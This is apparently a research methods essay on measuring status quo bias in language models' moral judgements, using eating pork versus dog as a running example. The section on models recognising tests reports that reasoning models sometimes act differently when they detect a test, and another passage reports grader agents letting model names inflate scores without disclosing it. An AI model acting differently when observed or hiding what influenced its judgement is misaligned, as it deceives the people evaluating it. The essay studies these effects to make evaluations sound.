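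Keeping raters blind to the hypothesis stops them from tilting the match towards it, but they can still share the bias under study, because they also grew up where eating pork is normal. Suppose they rate the wrongness of eating pork at 3 out of 10, and the researcher pairs it with a rare practice that also scores 3. If commonness has lowered the pork rating by 4 points, it should be 7, and the two practices are far from similar in moral weight. A model with exactly the raters' bias would judge them alike and appear unbiased. It's safer to ask raters about specific factors, such as how much the animal suffers and how much the eater gains, and to describe the animal without naming its species.

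A third method uses factorial vignettes, which are short stories that differ in one feature at a time. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and made three kinds of change. They spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. The effect of a change is:

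shift = chance of choosing to break the rule after the change − chance before it

Most shifts in the 22 models were between 5 and 15 percentage points, towards breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people, replacing the stranger had the largest effect, at about 12 points. Relationships alone can therefore change a verdict, so a comparison of eating pork and eating dog that doesn't specify whose dog it was may show a gap unrelated to how common each practice is.

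Rewording a scenario can also change the verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a design that pairs each of five paraphrases of a scenario with each of five levels of a morally relevant feature, such as the sensitivity of the information someone requests from a bank. With 100 answers for each of the 25 combinations, researchers can check whether changing the feature affects the verdict more than paraphrasing does.

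Factorial vignettes also have a philosophical weakness. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his cousin with one who finds his cousin drowning and lets him die. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either. *The Significance of Value Additivity* describes Shelly Kagan's objection, made in *The additive fallacy* (1988), that such arguments rely on a hidden assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. A feature might make no difference in one setting and a large difference in another. For example, whether an animal was someone's pet might matter little if it died of old age and a lot if a thief sold it to a butcher. Crossing all the features reveals such interactions, but only among the features the researcher chose to vary.

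The fourth method is to invent a practice with no history. The prompt might describe an imaginary farm animal and how it lives, then state that either 90% or 10% of people in an imaginary country eat it. The two versions are otherwise identical, so this method gives the closest match of the four. But a sentence about an imaginary country is a weak substitute for the many pork recipes in a model's training text. A model could ignore the 90% and still be lenient towards eating pork. It may also judge the imaginary animal by the real one it most resembles, so the description should avoid anything too similar to a pig or a dog.

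### Reporting results when people dispute the match

No pair of practices will satisfy everyone, so a researcher can use several pairs and state what a reader has to believe to accept that the two practices in each have similar moral weight. The gaps in this table are invented, and every prompt says that the meat is legal.

| Pair | What the reader must accept | Gap in moral caveats |
|---|---|---|
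| Pork and dog from identical farms | Dogs' role as companions gives a stranger no special reason to spare them | 40 points |
| Pork and capybara from identical farms | Pigs and capybaras suffer about equally | 15 points |
| An imaginary animal eaten by 90% or by 10% | How many people eat an animal isn't itself a reason | 5 points |

A reader who thinks companionship protects all dogs will reject the dog pair but may accept the capybara pair. Readers who reject the capybara pair because they doubt that capybaras suffer as much as pigs can still accept the imaginary animal. If all three gaps are larger than chance would produce, the finding that the model is lenient towards common practices doesn't depend on settling either dispute, although the estimate of how lenient it is does. The 5 points come from a different and weaker comparison, so they aren't a minimum for pork. If only the dog pair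 showed a gap, the finding would depend on rejecting the argument from companionship, and the researcher would have to say so.

The researcher should choose the pairs and write down the assumptions behind them before seeing any answers, as Liga and colleagues did with their rule for keeping pairs. Otherwise, if the capybara comparison showed no gap, the researcher could easily dismiss the result by deciding that capybaras were a poor match.

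## Measuring whether a model treats a practice as the default

A model treats a practice as the default if it responds as though the practice needs no defence. Once researchers have chosen their pairs, they can look for this in the verdicts the model gives when asked and in several features of its replies to users who only want help.

| Measure | What the researcher counts |
|---|---|
| Verdict | How acceptable the model rates the practice |
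| Unprompted caveat | Replies with a moral reservation the user didn't ask for |
| Refusal | Replies that withhold some or all of the help |
| Euphemism | Mild words for a harm, such as "processed" for "killed" |
| Demand for justification | Replies that ask users to explain why they do something |

Suppose two users each ask whether it's all right to roast a shoulder for a party, and how long it takes. One has pork and the other has dog, and both bought the meat legally from a licensed butcher. These replies are invented:

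- Pork: "Yes, that's fine. Give it five hours at 150°C and let it rest before you carve."
- Dog: "Yes, that's fine. Give it five hours at 150°C and let it rest before you carve. Farms often keep these animals in bad conditions, so think about where yours came from. Some guests may be upset, so tell them beforehand."

The verdicts are the same, so recording only the verdicts would show no difference. But the dog reply contains an unprompted caveat about farms that would apply equally to most pork. The remark about guests is a practical warning, and it's accurate because few people expect dog at a party. Researchers would do well to count such warnings separately, since a model can give them without holding the rarer food to a higher moral standard.

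Refusals complicate the count of caveats, because a model that refuses writes no recipe to add a caveat to. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests for dog-meat recipes and adds a caveat to 30 of the other 60, half of the recipes it writes carry a caveat, but 70 of the 100 users meet some resistance. The second figure is the fairer one to compare with results for pork. Partial refusals are harder to spot. For example, a model might leave the cooking time out of a dog-meat recipe. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid giving users a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them why. It also wants Claude, by default, not to share personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. A model may therefore withhold a verdict because of a policy, and researchers shouldn't score that as either mild or harsh.

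Counting euphemisms requires a similar precaution. Jotautaitė and colleagues found them in 53.8% of responses to prompts about killing, processing or eating farmed animals, and far less often for other animals. But the models had refused nearly all the prompts about other animals, which left little text in which a euphemism could appear. English also has the word "pork" for pig meat and no equivalent for dog meat, so a count that included "pork" would show a difference whatever the model's attitude. It's safer to count only words that exist for both animals. Word choice does affect readers. *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, a review, describes research in Norway in which replacing "beef" and "pork" with "cow" and "pig" increased people's empathy and disgust and made them less willing to eat meat.

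Researchers can compare which users a model asks to justify their choices. For example, a man might say that he has stopped eating pork and ask for dinner ideas. If the model asks him why he stopped, but never asks another user why he eats pork, it treats eating pork as the position that needs no explanation. Some of these questions are useful, because a man who avoids pork for religious reasons may still want beef, so researchers would count only the questions that the task doesn't require.

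### Crossing the practice with its stated frequency

Any of these measures can reveal a gap between how a model treats eating pork and eating dog, but none of them shows how much of the gap comes from how common each practice is. To measure that, researchers can use a 2×2 design that varies which animal people eat and how common the prompt says eating it is. The prompts describe an imaginary country where either 90% or 10% of adults eat the animal. The law, the farms and people's opinion of those who eat it are the same in all four versions. In each session, the model sees one version and rates how acceptable it is to eat the meat, from 0 to 100. The averages in this table are invented.

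| | Common | Rare | Effect of stated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pig** | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| **Dog** | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| **Effect of the practice** | 20 | 25 | |

In most Western countries, people commonly eat pigs and rarely eat dogs. The gap that corresponds to the real world is therefore 70 − 30 = 40 points. Averaging the two effects in each direction splits it into two parts:

- stated frequency: (15 + 20) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points
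- the practice itself: (20 + 25) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points

The total drop from the common pig to the rare dog is 40 points, and there are two routes between them. Making the pig rare lowers the score by 15 points, and replacing it with a rare dog lowers it by another 25. Alternatively, replacing the common pig with a common dog lowers the score by 20 points, and making the dog rare lowers it by another 20. The split averages each change's effect over the two routes, so the parts add up to the total difference for any four scores.

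The sum is exact because of arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the two influences are independent. In this example, frequency changes the rating by 5 points more for dogs than for pigs. An effect of 0 for pigs and 35 for dogs would also average 17.5, so researchers should report all four ratings.

The 17.5 points are the commonness effect. Some of it may be reasonable if the model inferred something relevant from the percentage, for example that pigs are rare in this country because they carry a disease. The 22.5 points are harder to interpret because they may reflect a real moral difference between pigs and dogs, familiarity that the model learned in training, or both. A sentence about an imaginary country doesn't erase that familiarity. Convention would explain at most 17.5 points of the gap if none of the 22.5 points came from familiarity, and nearly the whole gap if all of them did.

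A model's answers may also not reflect the stated figure. Researchers can check this by asking, in separate sessions, how many people in the story eat the animal and what the neighbours think of them. If the model answers that most people there disapprove of eating dog, the prompt has not held approval constant.

The same design works for caveats if the user mentions in passing where she lives and how common the meat is there. But if a model never adds a caveat to pork recipes, the share with caveats can't fall any further. The measured effect of frequency on pork will then be zero, even if the model judges pork more leniently when told that it is common. Ratings are more likely to show such a change.

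### How the form of the question affects the answer

The answer format can change a model's verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested Llama 2, a model from 2023, on dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes had failed. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the model's choices.

Newer models have similar problems. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, with different amounts of reasoning, in 1.35 million trials. The form of the answer affected responses in at least one way for all 23 combinations of model and settings.

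The basic tool is a flip pair, two versions of a question that reverse one feature of the answer. For pork, the versions could be "Do you approve of eating it?" and "Do you oppose eating it?" (Action and omission frames differ from these because they reverse what standing by would lead to.) Let *p*₊ be the share of answers that favour eating pork when "yes" expresses that view, and *p*₋ the share when "no" expresses it. Then:

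- stance: *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1
- bias: *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Both measures range from −1 to 1. If a model answers "yes" to the first question 80% of the time and "no" to the second 40% of the time, its stance is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 and its bias is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The model leans slightly towards approval and more strongly towards answering "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything has a stance of 0 and a bias of 1.

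The bias has several possible sources. "Yes" comes first in the phrase "yes or no", so Huang repeated the questions with "no" first. When "yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 a preference for whichever option came last.

An audit that reverses both the wording and the order can still miss a model's tendency to affirm whatever a question proposes. Such a model might affirm both that it approves of a practice and that it opposes it. In a yes-or-no question, affirming always means using the word "yes", so the audit can measure only the combined effect of this tendency and any bias for or against the word. If the model leans towards affirming but away from the word, the two can cancel out.

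To separate word bias from attachment to the affirmative verdict, Huang used neutral labels, so that A could mean "I do" in one version and "I don't" in the next. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a word bias of only −0.03, which could have been chance, but its attachment to the affirmative verdict was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest in the study. This model would still pass a balanced audit, while Sonnet 4.5 would fail one badly even though its attachment to the affirmative verdict was close to zero.

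Asking about pork and dog in the same form doesn't make these effects cancel. Huang found that a model's bias is largest where it is nearly undecided and disappears where it is firmly decided, a pattern that this equation describes:

*p*± = 1 ÷ (1 + e^[−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*])

Here *θ* is the model's stance, *m* is the pull of the answer form, and *s* is how gradually its answers change as its stance does. Suppose *θ* is 0.8 for eating pork and 0.1 for eating dog, *s* is 0.2, and the model has a pull towards "no", with *m* at −0.3. With these invented values, the equation gives:

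| Question | Answers favouring pork | Answers favouring dog | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there were no pull | 98% | 62% | 36 points |
| "Do you approve?" | 92% | 27% | 65 points |
| "Do you oppose?" | 100% | 88% | 12 points |
| Average of both questions | 96% | 57% | 39 points |

The model's stances are the same in every row. Asking only whether the model approves would give a gap nearly twice the actual size, and asking only whether it opposes would give a gap a third of the actual size. The average of the two is close to the correct figure.

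Yes-or-no answers can also hide an effect. A model with high confidence that eating pork is acceptable will answer "yes" whether the prompt gives a frequency of 90% or 10%, even if the lower figure slightly reduces that confidence.

Huang used two methods to recover a more stable stance. In one, the models rated each course of action and its alternative separately, under 24 conditions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average rating of one course from that of the other to get a stance between −1 and 1. On this scale, estimates from equivalent forms typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, while some biases in the yes-or-no answers approached 0.9.

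The other method let the models state a decision in their own words, which a separate model then classified. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the classifications and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. Stances from free text correlated closely with stances from ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. This agreement is a good reason to use both methods for contested practices. But the dilemmas were well known and may have appeared in the models' training data, so stances on less familiar practices could be less stable.

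### Why more repeats don't replace more pairs

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers repeat their questions. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers per scenario in fresh sessions, ten for each combination of three wordings and two orders of the options. Repeats give a more precise estimate for each scenario, but they don't show how the model would respond to other scenarios.

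Suppose a researcher has ten matched pairs and requests every recipe a thousand times, which makes 20,000 replies. The true gap in caveats varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 25 points. Comparing a single common-meat reply with a single rare-meat reply adds chance variation with a standard deviation of 60 points. The standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the average over all such pairs, is:

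standard error = √(25²/*K* + 60²/(*K* × *n*))

where *K* is the number of pairs and *n* is the number of repeats.

| Pairs | Repeats | Replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 9.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 7.9 points |
| 40 | 25 | 2,000 | 4.4 points |

With ten pairs, going from 100 repeats of each pair to 1,000 takes 18,000 more replies and improves the estimate by only 0.2 points, because repeats don't add new pairs. Using 40 pairs with 25 repeats each takes a tenth as many replies as ten pairs with 1,000 repeats and nearly halves the error.

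If the researcher mistakenly treated the 10,000 comparisons as independent, the standard error would be √(25² + 60²) ÷ √10,000 = 0.65 points, and an average gap of 10 points would seem certain. But the 95% confidence interval calculated from ten pairs runs from about −8 to 28, so there may be no gap.

Counting repeated outputs from the same prompt as independent is an easy mistake to overlook because it doesn't change the estimate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that it shrinks the standard error by roughly the square root of the number of repeats. The paper avoided this mistake in a set of 5,200 graded outputs from only eight distinct prompts. With 650 outputs per prompt, the standard error would have been about 25 times too small.

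Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*n* − 1)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same pair. In the recipe example, *ρ* is 25² ÷ (25² + 60²) ≈ 0.15, and the design effect is about 149. The 10,000 comparisons are therefore only as precise as about 67 independent ones. Asking about 67 different pairs once each would give the same precision with 134 replies instead of 20,000.

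The simplest solution is to average the repeats within each pair and calculate the uncertainty from the ten averages. Huang similarly calculated uncertainty over dilemmas, so the 1.35 million trials counted as at most 18 cases in any comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that also works when groups differ in size:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + *S*/*N*²)

SE is the ordinary standard error and *N* is the number of scores. To get *S*, researchers take each pair of scores in the same group, multiply their deviations from the overall average, and add up the products, counting each pair twice. If scores in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the overall average, *S* is positive and the resulting standard error is larger than SE.

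Formulas of this kind tend to underestimate the error when there are few groups, and *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50. With only ten pairs, a researcher can instead count how many gaps point the same way. If each gap were as likely to favour the rare practice as the common one, nine or more of the ten would point the same way only about 2% of the time.

Pairs that share a practice aren't independent either. If pork appears in six of the ten pairs, a quirk in how the model handles pork affects all six. The uncertainty should therefore reflect the number of different practices, and adding a pair with sweatshop clothing or frequent flying would help more than a seventh pair with pork.

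### Judges that share the bias

Ratings need no grader, but researchers often use a model judge to find the caveats in thousands of recipes. A judge that treats pork as unremarkable might miss 30% of the caveats in pork recipes but only 5% of those in dog recipes. If 20 of 100 recipes for each meat contain a caveat, it will report 14 for pork and 19 for dog, even though the true rates are equal.

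Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The judges were five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was 0.21. For *n* judges:

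effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The ten judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the errors of the two groups hardly overlapped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

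These correlations could miss the bias that matters most for contested practices, because they count only departures from the reference labels as errors. If the people who wrote the labels also find pork unremarkable, a judge that overlooks the pig's life will count as correct.

Researchers can test for that bias by changing only the animal. They take one reply, replace "pork" with "dog", and ask the judge about each version in a separate session. If its answers differ consistently, the difference comes from the judge. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used the same principle to test AI coding agents as graders. They gave the agents answers written by one model but labeled with the names of several. The agents scored answers higher under the names of more capable models, and mostly didn't disclose that the names had influenced them. Telling the agents to grade fairly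 removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex, so researchers can't rely on such an instruction.

A narrow question also reduces the influence of the judge's own views. "Does the reply mention how the animal lived or died?" is better than "Is the reply balanced?", which requires the judge to decide how much criticism pork deserves.

As a further check, human coders read a random sample of replies for each meat, with the animal's name blacked out and without knowing the hypothesis or the judge's answers. The researcher then calculates the judge's error rate separately for each meat, since an overall rate would hide the problem in the pork example. Blacking out the name won't always conceal the animal, because a remark about loyal companions, for example, still reveals that it is a dog.

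At least two people should code each reply, so that the researcher can measure how well they agree. Simple agreement can be misleading when caveats are rare. If two coders each marked a random 10% of replies as containing a caveat, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce 82% agreement on these replies, so coders who agree on 90% of them have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Huang's human check was blind and concentrated on difficult cases, but it used only one coder.

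### Models that recognise a test

A request to rate the eating of dogs in an imaginary country looks more like a test than a message from someone making dinner. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark.

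The result is a score called AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had that company's highest score, so later models may well be better at telling tests from real transcripts.

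Li and colleagues measured an ability, but not whether models act on it. They also asked the models directly, and a model may not consider that it's being tested when nobody mentions it. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test. They may try to pass it, or comply more readily with harmful requests because there seem to be no real consequences. In a test about meat, a model might therefore add a caveat about the pig to appear careful, or leave out one about the dog because no real dog is involved.

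Test recognition could account for part of the gap if it changes the replies about one meat more than the other. A request for a dog recipe probably looks more like a test than a request for a pork recipe does, because fewer real users send one. A researcher can check by asking the model, in separate sessions, how likely each prompt is to come from a test, and then rewording the prompts until the model gives similar estimates for both meats.

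Plain messages may do more than elaborate disguises to keep a model from recognizing a test. Some researchers check for this recognition with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes mostly respond to the structured format typical of benchmarks and don't work reliably on free-form prompts. If a probe detects nothing in an informal dinner request, that is therefore weak evidence that the model took the request for a real one.

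Researchers can also place the moral choice inside an ordinary errand, such as booking a trip, and compare the results with those from an obvious questionnaire. If the gap is about the same in both, the model recognizing a test probably doesn't explain it. Researchers may learn little about how the model answers everyday requests, such as for help with dinner, if the gap appears only in the questionnaire.

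## What existing moral benchmarks count as the right answer

A researcher could look for status quo bias with an existing moral benchmark instead of writing matched pairs from scratch. Most of these benchmarks have consensus labels, meaning an answer counts as right because human raters agreed on it. If the raters consider eating pork ordinary, a model that does too will score well.

The best-known moral benchmarks date from 2020 to 2023, when researchers mainly wanted to know whether language models had any grasp of everyday morality. They compare a model's judgements with a reference answer, which is still the usual method. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' moral competence. Of these, 52 used a reference answer, usually from crowd workers or experts, and 28 checked whether a model's verdicts were consistent.

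### Where the labels come from

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, online workers wrote short first-person scenarios in which the narrator does either something clearly wrong or something that isn't clearly wrong. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. They also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster behaved badly, and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

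Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know whether models can predict widespread moral judgements. In their GPT-3 prompt on justice and duty, they asked whether "most people" would find a statement reasonable. This is a fair test of whether a model can identify a group's injunctive norms, and a model could pass it even if its own judgements differ from most people's. The score is misleading only when someone reads it as a measure of how good the model's own moral judgement is.

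The labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When workers in India relabelled the commonsense test scenarios, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. But these scenarios had already been filtered for agreement, so we can infer little from this figure about how the two groups would compare on disputed ones.

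*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 "rules of thumb" such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Crowd workers wrote them as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old, in response to 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Workers then placed the judgement in each rule on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The middle point is "Expected / OK", which the instructions define as "Normal; generally expected by society". The scale therefore gives permissible and usual behaviour the same label, and has no separate label for behaviour that is acceptable but odd, such as wearing a cape to the supermarket.

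The workers recorded the judgement that each rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it, and separately estimated how many people would agree. Controversial rules could therefore stay in the collection, marked as controversial. None of the ratings measures how many people engage in a practice, so the data can't separate how common a practice is from how many people approve of it.

MoralChoice, the source of the dilemmas in the omission bias benchmark described earlier, comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, each with one favourable and one unfavourable action. For example, a lifeguard can swim out to someone struggling in the water or ignore them. In its 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions are unfavourable, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. Most of the 28 models tested chose the commonsense action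 in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were very uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones.

Even high-ambiguity scenarios can end up with a conventional answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reuses MoralChoice, states that one of the two actions in each of these scenarios is closer to common sense, and includes the dilemma about the injured deer among its examples.

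### Delphi and the difference between describing and prescribing

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a model that judged everyday acts. Delphi was trained on a collection that included Social Chemistry and the commonsense part of ETHICS. Its developers put a demonstration online, where anyone could type in an action and receive a judgement.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in 2022 that Delphi conflated describing norms with prescribing them. It was trained on what crowd workers thought, but it gave users plain verdicts such as "It's wrong". Talat and colleagues argued that a system that gives moral verdicts reinforces some norms whatever its developers intend. The developers replied that Delphi was a research prototype for studying how far a model can capture people's moral judgements, including where it fails, and that nobody should take advice from it.

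The reply makes the developers' intention clear, but it doesn't change how the verdict reads to a user. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) were more explicit about what their model's scores meant. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, they extracted moral scores for phrases from BERT, an early language model, and compared them with the share of people who answered "yes" to moral questions about the same actions. They warned that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

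### How a filter for agreement treats a contested practice

Some contested practices never reach the raters. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided asking workers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political stories from the Reddit set. The rule for keeping items determines what happens to the rest, such as a practice that 80% of people accept and 20% think is wrong.

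| Collection | Rule | What happens to the practice |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short scenarios | At least 4 of 5 raters agree | Usually kept, with the label "not wrong" |
| ETHICS, Reddit stories | At least 95% of votes agree | Left out |
| ETHICS, contentious stories | Votes split between 40% and 60% | Left out |
| Social Chemistry | No minimum agreement | Kept, as a judgement that 75–90% share |

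The practice is too disputed to belong with the clear Reddit stories but not disputed enough to belong with the contentious ones. Hendrycks and colleagues used the contentious set, about 1,000 unlabelled stories, to test whether models could recognise disagreement. Models at the time could barely do so, with AUROC scores between 0.56 and 0.69 (guessing gives 0.5).

With only five raters, the first rule is also partly a matter of luck. If each rater is a random draw from a population in which a share *p* accepts the practice, then:

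chance of keeping the item = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5(1 − *p*)⁴*p*

The first two terms are the chance that at least four raters accept the practice, and the last two are the chance that at least four reject it.

| Share who accept the practice | Chance of keeping the item | Chance that a kept item has the label "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 60% | 42% | 79% |
| 80% | 74% | 99% |
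| 95% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

More than a third of evenly split questions would pass the filter as clear, and their labels would depend on which five people answered. When 80% of people accept a practice, three quarters of the items stay in, and nearly all of them carry the conventional answer. The filter therefore removes some contested practices and makes others look settled.

The examples the researchers printed give some idea of what they treat as settled. Forbes and colleagues illustrate near-universal agreement with the rule that it's bad to hurt your pets deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues mention kicking one's dog as a basic case of wrongdoing. Neither example helps compare the treatment of pigs with that of dogs. One of Forbes and colleagues' model rules, that it's usually OK not to tip cashiers in shops, touches slightly on pay.

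### Why a biased model can outscore a consistent one

Suppose a benchmark uses the majority answer of 100 raters as its label, and 80 of them say it is acceptable to buy a cheap shirt from a factory with poor labour conditions. A model that says the purchase is acceptable because everyone does it gets the point, while one that says it is unacceptable because the factory's fire doors are locked does not. The second model would get the same score whether 49 raters agreed with it or none did.

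Losing one point matters little in a benchmark with thousands of items. The problem is larger when the benchmark also contains a rare practice of similar moral weight. Suppose 80 of the 100 raters accept eating pork and 80 reject eating dog, although both animals come from identical farms.

| Model's verdicts | Score | Treats the two meats alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Pork acceptable, dog wrong | 2 out of 2 | No |
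| Both acceptable | 1 out of 2 | Yes |
| Both wrong | 1 out of 2 | Yes |
| Pork wrong, dog acceptable | 0 out of 2 | No |

To get full marks, a model must draw the same distinction as the raters rather than judge the cases alike. This scoring is right if there is a good reason for the distinction. But if the distinction reflects status quo bias, the benchmark rewards that bias, and training a model to score higher would strengthen the model's bias.

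Scoring a model against all the raters' answers instead of the majority's can still reward status quo bias. If a model gets a point whenever it agrees with a randomly chosen rater about the shirt, one that always answers "acceptable" scores 80% on average. One that answers "acceptable" 80% of the time, as the raters do, scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and one that always objects scores 20%. A researcher could instead compare the model's distribution of answers with the raters', so that the 80–20 model would score best, but then a model with exactly the raters' bias would get a perfect score.

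Snoswell and colleagues add that a group's combined judgements can be inconsistent even when each member's are not. Here is an invented example with three raters:

| | It's wrong to make animals suffer for a tastier meal | Buying factory-farmed meat does this | Buying factory-farmed meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Rater 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Rater 3** | No | Yes | No |
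| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that gave the majority's answer to the first two questions and drew the obvious conclusion would lose the point on the third, the question about meat. The four-out-of-five rule prevents this if the same five people answer every question and are consistent. When four accept each premise, at least three accept both and therefore accept the conclusion, so at most two can reject it. The question about meat then can't get four rejections, and the researchers throw it out unless a fourth rater accepts the conclusion.

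Snoswell and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for a moral ground truth except in extreme cases. The discussion of baselines covers whether majority opinion could still be a defensible standard for a model.

### Scoring the reasons

Snoswell and colleagues propose that researchers instead test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, judges morally similar situations consistently, and makes only understandable mistakes.

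The first requirement would stop a benchmark from penalizing criticism of a common practice, but it wouldn't reveal the bias. Many people would place both "eating pork is fine" and "eating dog is wrong" within the acceptable range, and a model could give both answers. The consistency requirement could expose the difference if the researcher has already argued that the two cases are similar.

They also point out that almost every test presents a neat scenario in which the morally relevant features already stand out, which they compare to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model". This criticism applies especially to common practices, because part of the suspected bias is a failure to notice that there is anything to discuss, and a scenario that describes the crowded shed already draws attention to it. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and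 had them pick out what mattered.

MoReBench (2025) scores a model's reasoning without requiring a correct verdict. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a rubric listing what a good analysis should include, and a model judge checks the answer against each criterion. Models did less well than their developers might have hoped, but *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that flaws in the test partly explain the results.

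Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 first did the philosophers' task, writing rubrics for 100 dilemmas. Their rubrics covered 84% to 89% of what the human rubrics contained, whereas their ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. The models often left a consideration out of an essay even though they could produce it when asked for a list.

They then checked the human criteria against MoReBench's instruction that each should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for criteria that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models altered 5,043 of 11,450 criteria, or 44%, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

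The first result is good evidence that a model that gives few reasons in an answer may still know others. It is weaker evidence of skill, since Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%. The second result has a further weakness, because both models that revised the criteria were among the 13 then scored under the new criteria.

The first result suggests comparing the considerations a model lists on request with those it raises unprompted when discussing a contested practice. If a model lists the pig's suffering when asked for relevant considerations but leaves it out when asked about dinner, the omission isn't due to ignorance. MoReBench doesn't reward the conventional verdict, but it can't detect status quo bias without matched cases. A researcher could add them by putting "considers how the animal lived" in the rubrics for both a dilemma about eating pork and one about eating dog. If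 the model met that criterion in 80 of 100 analyses of dog and 50 of 100 analyses of pork, the 30-point gap would need explaining, whatever verdicts the model reached.

The instruction about generality could interfere, though. If most people's good answers about pork never mention the pig, a reviewer might remove the criterion as too specific, and the rubric would again reflect the raters' sense of what is ordinary.

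### Questions without a consensus

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree and counted how often models stayed neutral. Their benchmark draws on ten datasets, including Social Chemistry. Where response counts were available, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. This filter would also exclude the practice that 80% of people accept.

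They tested five models in different roles. As answerers, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they either compared two answers, one for each side, or scored them separately, and a tie counted as neutral. In the last role, a model judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The table gives the share of neutral results on 100 public controversies from the website ProCon.

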